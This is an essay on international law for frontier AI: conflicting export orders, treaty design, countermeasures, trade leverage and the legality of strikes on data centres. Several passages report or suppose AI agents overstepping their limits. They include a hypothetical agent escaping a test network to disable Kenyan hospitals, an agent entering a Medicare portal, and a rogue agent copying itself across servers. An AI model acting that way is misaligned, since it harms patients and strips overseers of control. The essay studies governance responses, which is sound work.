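Frontier developers have more to lose, because they earn a lot of money from European customers. The AI Act will therefore probably be effective at regulating foreign companies that want to sell in Europe. It would do little to regulate a developer that doesn't want to sell there, and nothing for the hospital in Nairobi. Kenya could copy the rule, but its market is much smaller, so developers would lose less by leaving it.

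### Conflicting orders

The more states regulate the same developer, the more likely their orders are to conflict. A US directive in June 2026 led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days, which shows how quickly one state's order can affect all the others.

Anthropic received the directive on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive applied to foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Commerce Department had required a licence for any foreign person's access (S&P Global, 2026). The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, and notes that the order could also apply to a company whose internal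 software passed a foreign employee's request to the model.

American export controls can apply to a model that never leaves the country, because American law treats some transfers of technology to foreigners within the United States as exports. Lawyers call these "deemed exports". According to Tech Policy Press, it is debatable whether existing law clearly treats access to an AI model as a deemed export.

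Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. It said the software flaws somebody had found by bypassing Fable 5's safeguards were minor, and that other public models could find them too. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the government had assessed the risk itself. He also said that such a letter did not need the review by other departments that a licence application would receive, as S&P Global reports.

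Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the department eased some of the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June. A list attached to the letter determined which organisations, and which of their foreign employees, could use the model. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to deal with security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models.

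Allies had no say in this. In *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, Key (2026) cites a report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond, and asks what would happen if banks and public services already depended on the models. A European Commission spokesman said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

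The directive did not create a true conflict of laws. No British or European statute obliged Anthropic to keep the models available, so the company could obey the United States without breaking the law elsewhere. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the US Supreme Court rejected a similar claim of conflict from London insurers who had followed British law, because British law allowed but did not require the conduct that American law prohibited. Likewise, a developer that must report incidents to one regulator within 72 hours and to another within 15 days can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours.

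But a conflict was only weeks away, because the Commission's power to evaluate models took effect on 2 August. If the directive had still been in force then, Anthropic would have needed an American licence before letting a French official test Fable 5. The directive also covered British government testers, and Anthropic says Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards before its release. The directive was meant to reduce danger, but it could have stopped other states from doing their own safety work.

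In 1982 a similar dispute left companies facing contradictory orders from different countries. The United States forbade foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. France ordered one of them, Dresser France, to deliver its compressors. Dresser complied with the French order, and the United States cut it off from American exports. A Dutch court ordered another subsidiary, Sensor, to honour its contract, because the company was Dutch and the United States had no jurisdiction over it. The US government withdrew the ban that November, after five months.

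An AI treaty could prevent some of these conflicts by guaranteeing that other parties' regulators may keep testing a model during a suspension. It could also give an order to stop priority over an order to continue until the states have consulted, since a pause is usually easier to reverse than a disaster. That rule would need a time limit and a duty to give reasons, because a government could otherwise use safety as a pretext to cut off its rivals, and because a sudden stop can endanger patients in a hospital that relies on the model.

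### One lead state

Governments could make one state responsible for supervising the whole of a developer. Banking regulators adopted this approach after the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) collapsed in 1991. BCCI's holding company was in Luxembourg, its two main banks were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers worked largely from London. No single supervisor saw all its accounts, which helped it hide enormous losses and fraud. In 1992 the Basel Committee, which brings together the main banking supervisors, agreed that one capable home authority should supervise each international banking group as a whole. The EU later required banks to have their head office in the same country as their registered office.

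A lead supervisor can see the whole company, but the other countries then depend on one government, which may be too small for the task. The Icelandic bank Landsbanki offered online savings accounts called Icesave in Britain and the Netherlands, with Iceland as the main supervisor. When the bank failed in October 2008, the British and Dutch governments paid more than 300,000 savers in their countries. In 2013 a European court ruled that Iceland had not broken the rules on deposit guarantees by failing to ensure that these savers were paid.

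Ship registration is also a lead-state system, with the added weakness that the company chooses the lead state. Canada could usefully collect all incident reports about Larkfield and add up the company's computing in Norway and elsewhere, but the other states would be unwise to give up their own powers in return.

### Overlapping duties for all linked states

With port inspections, states check foreign ships themselves instead of relying on the lead state. In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities agreed in Paris that each would inspect a quarter of the foreign ships visiting its ports and detain the unsafe ones. They share the results with one another. The share of inspected ships they detained fell from nearly one in ten around 2000 to about one in 25 in recent years. Other reforms also contributed to the decline, and some of the worst ships now avoid European ports, as many tankers carrying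 Russian oil have done since 2022.

In the AI equivalent, Norway would check Larkfield's licence before allowing a training run, and Singapore would check it before hosting the model. Neither would have to trust Canada. An error by one state would matter less, and the company would gain little from a lenient home state.

When several states regulate the same developer, their requirements are duplicated. HSF Kramer warns that companies hit by a cyberattack should expect several reporting deadlines at once. EU network security rules, for example, require an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month, while data protection law has its own 72-hour deadline. If six governments each demanded a complete test of Larkfield's model, there would also be six more places from which spies could steal it.

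Mutual recognition would reduce this burden. In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, starting with testing methods and incident reports that are comparable across borders. Biometric Update notes that the convention would still have to settle whether countries recognise each other's evaluations. The Paris port inspectors could share results because they check ships against the same international standards, but comparable standards for AI do not yet exist.

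### Duties by role

The Montreux Document of 2008 divides responsibility for private military companies by each state's relationship to them. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross led the work, and 17 states, including the United States, China and Iraq, agreed on the text. Nearly 60 now support it. A *contracting state* hires the company, a *territorial state* is where it operates, and a *home state* is where it is registered or, if its main management is in a different country, where that management is. For each role, the document summarizes existing legal duties and lists good practices, such as checking a company's past conduct before hiring it.

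One year earlier, guards from Blackwater, an American company working for the US State Department, had killed 17 Iraqi civilians at Nisour Square in Baghdad. Iraq, the territorial state, could not prosecute them because an order from the occupation period gave foreign contractors immunity. The United States was both the contracting state and the home state. An American jury convicted four guards in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

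The Montreux Document makes it harder for a state to claim that it did not know its part, but it is not binding and has no inspectors. It also did not stop Russia, which does not support it, from using the Wagner Group in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. Its method would nevertheless suit AI better than its record suggests, because a treaty could make the same lists compulsory:

- *Canada*, as home state, licenses Larkfield and collects its incident reports.
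- *Norway* checks the licence and measures the computing used for training.
- *Britain* protects researchers who report dangers and supervises the internal use of models.
- *Singapore* makes sure that somebody can identify users and cut off the service.
- *Japan* inspects the contractor's test network.
- *Kenya* requires hospitals to report attacks and passes the reports to the other five.

A fixed list of roles can become outdated. Before 2026, hardly any drafter would have thought to include the state where a contractor runs its tests. The treaty would need a fallback rule requiring any state that knows of a danger on its territory to act, even if its role is not on the list.

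### Consultation between states

Under the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997, each party must make it a crime to bribe foreign officials. Several parties often have jurisdiction over the same bribe, because the company, the payment and the employee are in different countries. If one of them asks, they must consult on which is best placed to prosecute. The convention does not specify which party should prosecute or require any party to defer to another.

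Consultation can work well when all the states want to enforce the law. In January 2020 Airbus settled bribery cases with France, Britain and the United States on the same day and agreed to pay about €3.6 billion. France received more than half, and the authorities took one another's penalties into account.

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention works badly when a state protects its own company. In December 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into BAE Systems' arms deals with Saudi Arabia after the Saudis threatened to end security cooperation. The convention forbids parties to let relations with another state influence bribery cases, but British judges let the decision stand. The United States pursued BAE over related conduct, and in 2010 the company agreed to pay a $400 million fine. OECD examiners had criticised Britain's outdated bribery law in public reports, and Parliament replaced it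 in 2010.

The BAE case thus continued after the home state gave up only because another state also had jurisdiction and was willing to act. In 2022 the campaign group Transparency International rated just two countries, the United States and Switzerland, as active enforcers of the ban on foreign bribery. In February 2025 the US president ordered a pause in new foreign bribery investigations. The Justice Department ended the pause in June and issued narrower guidelines.

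Consultation also comes too late to prevent an accident. In the Larkfield case, consultation would help Canada and Japan decide afterwards who fines Larkfield and who fines the contractor, and Kenya should be able to take part because its patients need compensation. Before the test, it would matter more that each state had its own duty. Japan would have to inspect the test network, and Canada would have to forbid Larkfield to use a contractor whose network nobody had inspected. If one state had neglected its duty, the other might still have found the wrong setting.

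## When a state fails to regulate or stays outside the treaty

Suppose Japan, in the Larkfield example, had joined the AI treaty but never inspected the contractor's test network. Kenya could accuse Japan of breaking its promise to regulate. If Japan had stayed outside the treaty, Kenya would have to rely on general international law, which is vaguer, or on economic and political pressure.

### Who may complain

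Under Article 42 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, Kenya is an "injured" state. Japan owed its duty to all the parties, but the breach affected Kenya specially because the agent disabled Kenyan hospitals.

A party can also count as injured without suffering damage if one state's breach radically changes the position of all the others. The Commission had disarmament treaties in mind, in which each party gives up weapons only because the rest do. A ban on large training runs could work the same way. One secret run might defeat the purpose of everyone else's restraint, though a neglected inspection in Japan would not.

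Suppose that Brazil is also a party but was not harmed. Article 48 lets any state complain if the duty protects a collective interest of a group of states it belongs to, or if states owe the duty to the international community as a whole. In 2012 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) accepted such a claim from Belgium, which had sued Senegal for neither prosecuting nor extraditing Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad accused of torture. The Court held that all parties to the Convention against Torture have a common interest in compliance, so Belgium did not need a special interest. In 2022 the Court used similar reasoning to let The Gambia bring a genocide case against Myanmar.

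Brazil could demand that Japan end the breach and compensate Kenya, but could not claim money for itself. The right to make this demand matters most when the injured country depends on the state in breach for trade or aid and would rather not complain alone. Drafters of an AI treaty should state expressly that each party owes the duty to all the others, so that nobody can argue that only the injured country may complain.

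It is less clear who could complain about a breach of customary law. In its climate opinion, the ICJ said that states owe everybody a duty to protect the climate, because everybody shares the atmosphere. Lawyers could make the same argument about a loss of human control over AI, but it would be hard to make about an AI agent that disables one hospital group in Nairobi.

### Cessation and reparation

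Japan would have to start inspecting test networks at once, even if it had already paid for the damage. The 2001 articles also require full reparation. Japan might have to restore the situation that existed before the breach, for example by helping to recover the patient records, and compensate Kenya for losses that can be measured in money, such as the cost of three days of cancelled operations. If neither is enough, Japan would also owe "satisfaction", usually a formal apology or an admission of the breach. An affected state could not expect much more than satisfaction in a case like the Medicare incident, where there was little known damage.

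Kenya would have to prove that Japan's neglect caused Kenya's losses. This would be easier to prove than in Bosnia's case over Srebrenica, because an inspector who checked the test network would probably have found the open internet connection. If the agent had escaped through a flaw that no expert knew about, Kenya would probably get no compensation.

A state that wins its case may still wait decades for compensation. In 1949 the ICJ ordered Albania to pay Britain £843,947 for the damage in the Corfu Channel. Albania refused, and the two governments settled only in 1992, for $2 million.

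### Countermeasures and their limits

If Japan ignored the claim, Kenya could take countermeasures, which means breaking one of its own obligations towards Japan to make Japan comply. For instance, it could suspend an agreement that lets Japanese airlines land in Nairobi. Kenya needs no legal justification for acts that are merely unfriendly, like cancelling a state visit, because they don't break any obligation.

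The 2001 articles set strict limits on countermeasures. Kenya must call on Japan to comply, announce its measures and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights before that. It may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with Japanese diplomats. It should choose reversible measures as far as possible, and it must lift them once Japan complies. Kenya also acts at its own risk, because its measures would be unlawful if a court later found that Japan had done enough.

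Countermeasures must also be proportionate. In 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from flying passengers on to Paris after they changed to a smaller plane in London. The United States considered this a breach of an aviation agreement and moved to bar Air France's flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators found that response acceptable because the dispute involved an important principle as well as Pan Am's losses. But in 1997 the ICJ held that Czechoslovakia had acted disproportionately when it answered Hungary's withdrawal from a joint dam project by diverting most of the Danube's water into its own canal.

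Kenyan countermeasures would put little pressure on Japan and even less on the United States, so Kenya would want other states to join in. Article 54 leaves open whether uninjured states may join. In 2022 the EU, the United States and others froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves although Russia had attacked only Ukraine, and many lawyers defend the freeze as a collective countermeasure. Governments disagree about whether states may take countermeasures to help the victim of a cyber operation. Estonia's president claimed in 2019 that they may, and the French government published the opposite view that year.

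Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the other parties can suspend a treaty with a state that seriously breaches it. If they stopped licensing their own developers, they would only make everyone less safe. Suspending benefits, such as shared test results, would be more sensible, so a treaty needs to offer benefits that its members would miss.

### Finding a court

A state can sue another at the ICJ only if both have consented. About 75 states, including Kenya and Japan, have accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, usually with exceptions, so the Court might hear a case by Kenya against Japan. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council with such an acceptance in force. The United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s because of the *Nicaragua* case, so Australia, which accepts the Court's jurisdiction, could not have sued the United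 States there over the Medicare incident without American consent.

States can also accept a court's jurisdiction in the AI treaty itself, but a party may withdraw that consent. In 2005 the United States left the protocol under which Germany had sued it over the execution of Walter LaGrand. Even compulsory proceedings do not ensure compliance. When the Philippines started an arbitration against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, China refused to take part, and it rejected the award after losing in 2016. When Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance with the judgment it had won against the United States, the United States vetoed the resolution.

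The UN General Assembly can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion without the consent of any particular state. Vanuatu, a Pacific island country of about 300,000 people, led the campaign for the climate opinion. A small country could campaign in the same way for an opinion on what due diligence requires of states that host frontier developers. The opinion would not bind the United States or China, but their governments would find it harder to claim that the law requires nothing.

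### States that never joined

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty binds only states that accept it, and Article 35 requires a state outside the treaty to accept an obligation expressly in writing. If Larkfield moved its training to a country that had not joined, the parties could not rely on the treaty to demand a licence, an inspection or a warning within 72 hours, even if every other country had joined.

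A non-party is still subject to the customary duty to prevent harm, though there are doubts about how that duty applies to software. The treaty's rules could also eventually become custom. In *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969), Denmark and the Netherlands argued that this had happened to a rule on sea boundaries in a treaty that West Germany had signed but not ratified. The ICJ disagreed, requiring evidence of widespread and representative support, including from the states whose interests the rule specially affected. For frontier AI, those states would surely include the United States and China, so a licensing rule that both rejected would have little chance of becoming custom.

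The Security Council can bind a state outside the treaty, but any permanent member can veto the decision. Sanctions therefore depend on the permanent members staying united, even when the target is a weak state. The Council has had sanctions on North Korea since 2006, but in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored violations. The Council could probably act against a dangerous project only if no permanent member wanted to shield the state where it was located.

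### Withholding chips

States can refuse to trade with a non-party without claiming any authority over its developers. The Montreal Protocol banned its parties from trading listed ozone-destroying chemicals with non-parties, and every UN member has now joined. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bars its parties from trading certain chemicals with states outside it. These bans probably encouraged countries to join, although both treaties also had wide political support.

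AI chips would suit this method because so few companies make them. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* points out that one American firm, Nvidia, designs the overwhelming majority of cutting-edge chips, while Taiwan has a monopoly on making them and the Netherlands has one on the machines used to make them. A country that refused to regulate its developers could therefore lose its supply of new chips, though it would keep the ones it had and might smuggle in more.

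It would be much harder to use the chip supply as leverage against the United States, which houses most of the world's AI computing power. Its allies have some influence, because American developers depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Forethought, a research organisation, discusses a "chips for frontier access" deal, in which middle powers keep supplying the United States with chips in exchange for continued access to advanced AI. The allies could later demand kill switches on American data centres in case the United States broke the deal. They could also try to trade chips for safety rules, but they would risk American retaliation, and several depend on the United States for defence.

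### Making market access conditional

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that middle powers regulate AI companies by setting conditions for access to their combined markets, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises their commentary for Project Syndicate. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa would join EU members in requiring testing before deployment and independent audits. The governments would also pool money for safety research, share test facilities and set up common systems for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want them to agree on a safety agenda before the Geneva AI Summit in June 2027.

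The proposal could cover more than the EU's AI Act does. A group of countries could admit a developer's products only if the developer also monitored its agents during internal training and testing. This condition would have covered the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal, even though OpenAI had never put that agent on the market.

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow some conditions on how foreign producers work. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp imports from countries that did not require their fishing boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but ruled against the ban because the United States had applied it rigidly and treated some countries worse than others. It upheld a more flexible version in 2001. By analogy, India could probably defend a safety condition that applied equally to all developers and let them meet it in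 different ways, but one that exempted Indian companies would be much harder to defend.

One country acting alone would achieve little. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes an adviser at a meeting in Ottawa who thought that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development. Canada had recently yielded to American pressure on a related matter, dropping its tax on large technology companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it in June 2025.

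A coalition would be harder to intimidate, but its members would have to turn away products that their own companies and hospitals want to use. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that joint action by middle powers is crucial but "should remain modest", aiming to preserve choice and bargaining power without confronting either superpower. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that advocates should turn from global governance to these countries' national interests. Governments have not yet shown that they would accept the sacrifices a coalition would require. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes September's joint statement on frontier models as "just a call to action".

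The EU is the natural core of such a coalition because it has a large market and can order AI products withdrawn from it. Developers would probably accept tests and audits that cost them less than losing the European, Indian and Japanese markets together. They would be more likely to leave those markets if the coalition demanded that they halt their most profitable work.

### Pressure on aviation regulators

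Weak national aviation regulators have long faced outside pressure. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, audits national regulators and publishes how well each meets its standards. It cannot ground an airline. Trager and colleagues, who model their certification plan on aviation, explain that national authorities enforce the standards by restricting flights from countries that fall short. China, for example, recognises foreign crew licences only if the rules under which they were issued meet ICAO standards.

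The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began its own assessments in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The FAA assesses a country's regulator, not individual airlines, and checks whether the country has suitable laws, enough trained inspectors and the power to correct safety problems. If the regulator fails the assessment, the country's airlines cannot start new services to the United States, though they can usually keep their existing ones.

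This pressure has often led to reforms, but at very different speeds:

| Country | Measure | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | FAA downgrade | January 2014 | April 2015 |
| Mexico | FAA downgrade | May 2021 | September 2023 |
| Thailand | FAA downgrade | December 2015 | April 2025 |
| Indonesia | EU ban on all its airlines | July 2007 | June 2018, after the EU had cleared some airlines earlier |

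India's government approved 75 more full-time inspectors in the month it was downgraded, after the FAA warned it of the problems. Airlines that lose business have a strong reason to press their government for such reforms. Nobody can be sure how many accidents these reforms prevented, because flying became safer in most of the world during the same years.

The method penalises good airlines for a bad regulator. While Mexico had its lower rating, Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States, but their American competitors could add flights to Mexico. Countries with few inspectors and little money suffer most. In June 2025 the EU had 169 airlines on its banned list, 142 of them because regulators in 17 states did not supervise them adequately.

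Inspectors can grade an AI regulator as well as the company it oversees. If a lenient state licensed Larkfield without examining it, other countries could restrict every developer from that state until the state hired competent staff. The restrictions would be unfair to careful developers there, but would give them a reason to demand better regulation.

### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, operates without a treaty. It grades countries on 40 recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. A country with serious weaknesses goes on its "grey list" if it promises to correct them. The FATF calls on other states to apply stricter measures to countries on its "black list", such as North Korea and Iran, and banks around the world take the listing into account.

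By 2024 the FATF had publicly identified more than 100 countries, and more than 80 had made enough reforms to leave the lists. Pakistan completed 34 required actions between 2018 and 2022. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. They tried to separate the effect of the list from the effects of a country's other problems, which is difficult because countries with weak regulators often have many other problems.

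The FATF's lists have changed laws more than results. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into their laws and institutions, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to make them work. An AI regulator could likewise pass an audit by publishing rules and forms without ever finding a dangerous model.

The lists also harm honest people. Many banks have stopped dealing with whole countries rather than check each customer, which makes it harder for migrants to send money home. The number of active links between banks in different countries fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, though the lists are only one reason. Governments can also use outside pressure as a pretext. Turkey cited FATF standards in 2020 when it passed a law that let its interior ministry suspend the leaders of charities. Under an AI list, a government might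 claim that safety required it to watch researchers or censor their work.

Powerful countries largely escape such pressure. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but it has never put the United States on the grey list. Aviation ratings and financial lists work because the countries applying the pressure control something that others need, and the United States controls much of it. With frontier AI, the United States would often be the target of the pressure. These methods are therefore more likely to discipline a small state that shelters developers than to change American or Chinese law.

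Trager and colleagues support their reliance on trade with a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and others, and write that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to work. The review covered 224 studies and found that most treaties failed to produce their intended effects. The only exceptions were treaties on trade and finance. This does not quite show that trade penalties would make a treaty on another subject effective. But the review also found that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice with the potential to make other treaties more effective, which gives Trager and colleagues some support.

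### What the superintelligence treaty allows

Most governments would find trade restrictions easier to defend than the measures in the draft superintelligence treaty from If Anyone Builds It. Article I would require each party to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" by other parties to prevent superintelligence in non-party states. Only parties could own or operate AI chips and chip factories that, unsupervised, could lead to superintelligence. A dispute process would aim to avoid unnecessary "Protective Actions".

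The parties could lawfully agree not to sell chips to a non-party, but under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention their agreement could not take away its right to use the chips it already has. The promise not to impede other parties' measures is risky for a state with allies outside the treaty, because it might conflict with a duty to defend an ally that another party attacked.

The drafters see superintelligence as comparable to a nuclear war, so their notes conclude that others must treat a non-signatory that creates it "accordingly". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It*, was more explicit in Time magazine in 2023, writing that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also from *If Anyone Builds It*, replies that few governments would defy a ban if they understood that superintelligence would kill them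 too. This is plausible for a government that shares the drafters' view of the danger, but one that disagreed would see the ban as an attempt to keep it weak and would have no reason to comply.

### When the UN Charter permits force

Suppose a company in a state outside the treaty is preparing a training run that most of the world's AI safety institutes expect to produce an uncontrollable model. That state's government refuses to intervene, and another state considers bombing the data centre.

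Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state. As *Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations* notes, every state is a party to the Charter, so its rules protect countries whether or not they join the AI treaty. Force is lawful if the territorial state consents or the Security Council authorises it. Otherwise a state normally has to justify force as self-defence, which Article 51 permits "if an armed attack occurs". The parties to an AI treaty cannot add an exception, because the ban on aggression is a peremptory norm, which states cannot contract out of.

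In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. Most governments would accept that a cyber operation can qualify if it kills people or causes great physical destruction. Training a model is not an attack, even if the model is dangerous. An accident probably wouldn't qualify either. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the Court gave weight to whether Iran had aimed its alleged attacks at the United States, and an AI agent that escaped from a laboratory would not reflect any state's decision to attack.

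The attacker in this example would also have to explain how a private company can commit an armed attack. The ICJ has mostly described self-defence as a response to attacks by states. Many governments have taken a wider view since 11 September 2001, and *Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations* concludes that acts by armed groups can be armed attacks if they are grave enough. But a company that trains models for customers has little in common with an armed group.

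### Imminence

Supporters of a strike would argue that a state need not wait until a rogue model has escaped, because by then every defence might fail. Many lawyers accept that a state may act against an imminent attack. They often cite the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

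Some lawyers now read imminence more flexibly and ask whether the state would have another chance to prevent the attack. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, expects the concept to adapt to new threats such as AI. On the flexible reading, the last day before a fatal training run could count as the last chance to act. But the state would still have to show that an attack was coming, and nobody could do that with close to the usual certainty. Experts have disagreed for years about when AI would become uncontrollable, and a state that wanted to strike first could always choose the most pessimistic forecast.

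Governments have often rejected force against a danger that is still developing. In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, claiming self-defence against future nuclear weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The strike may also have backfired, as the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that it led Iraq to begin a more determined, secret weapons programme.

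The dispute returned in February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that the attack fitted neither exception in the Charter, because the Security Council had not authorised it and Iran was not attacking either country at the time. Powerful states evidently still use force on disputed legal grounds, but this does not strengthen those grounds. If fear of a future capability were enough to justify force, China and the United States could each bomb the other's data centres.

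### The "unwilling or unable" doctrine

Some states claim a right to attack an armed group on another state's territory without that state's consent if it is unwilling or unable to deal with the group. Terranova traces the argument through several conflicts, including Turkey's operations in northern Iraq in the 1990s and the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. The United States, Britain and Australia have relied on this argument in Syria. Brazil, Mexico and other states object because they fear that strong countries will use the doctrine to decide for themselves when to enter weak ones.

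The doctrine applies only if the group has carried out an armed attack or, on the wider view, is about to, so it would not justify a strike merely because a state had no AI law. It could become relevant if terrorists used AI to shut down a foreign hospital system, people died, and the host government did nothing.

Terranova predicts that armed groups will use AI as a weapon and that the least developed countries will usually be unable to stop them. The current doctrine would then expose those countries to attack because they are poor. She therefore recommends dropping the word "unable", so that only unwillingness would count, and calls for more regulation of AI and investment in defences against it. Her change would protect a government that was doing its best, but the victim state would depend on that government's consent or on the Security Council while attacks continued. The victim could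 reduce this problem by offering technical help first, since a government that refused both to act and to accept help would start to look unwilling.

A duty to regulate could make it easier for a government to justify attacking a state that fails to regulate its AI developers. Lawyers whom Terranova cites judge a state's ability to deal with a threat partly by whether it has met its due diligence obligations. A government that wanted to attack could therefore cite a missing licensing law or an understaffed regulator as evidence that the state is unable to deal with the threat. An AI treaty should state that a breach of the duty to regulate gives no right to use force.

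### Necessity

A state that could not claim self-defence might plead necessity. Article 25 of the 2001 articles excuses an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. In March 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and leaked oil. British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. The International Law Commission cites the case as an example of necessity.

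A dangerous data centre resembles the *Torrey Canyon* in that other states may be unable to contain what escapes from it. But the tanker was a wreck on the high seas, while a data centre stands on another state's territory and may have people inside. Under Article 26, necessity cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggression. The peril must also be more than merely possible. In the Danube dam case, the ICJ rejected Hungary's plea because the feared environmental damage was too uncertain, though it accepted that a peril far in the future can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable.

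Necessity is more likely to excuse small cyber operations. If a rogue AI agent were copying itself from a rented server in another country and attacking hospitals, a victim state might break into that server to shut the agent down. This could violate the other state's sovereignty, but it would not normally amount to force. The victim state could avoid the legal problem if the treaty gave each party an emergency contact who could switch off the server within minutes.

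### Sabotage and air strikes

Strategists have already discussed attacks on rival AI projects. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the great powers would sabotage any rival's attempt to gain dominance through superintelligence, and that this threat would deter such attempts. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports on a paper in which Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, considers what the United States could do if China were about to develop AI that matches human intelligence. Stokes is much more cautious than the headline. He thinks cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He lists missiles and bombs as the final option and calls it the most dangerous.

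These papers are mostly about power between rivals rather than states that neglect their duty to regulate, which international lawyers have begun to discuss. *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, an October 2026 post on the blog Future of Citizenship, discusses what international law allows when a state considers using force against rogue AI.

Air strikes on data centres are feasible, as Iranian drones showed in March 2026 when they hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. According to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres*, the centres mainly supported civilian services such as banking and healthcare. The laws of war protect civilian objects unless they make an effective contribution to military action, and even then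 an attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians. A strike meant to stop a dangerous training run could also cut off computing services to hospitals that rely on the same data centre. The strike would fail if the developer had already copied the model to a data centre in another country.
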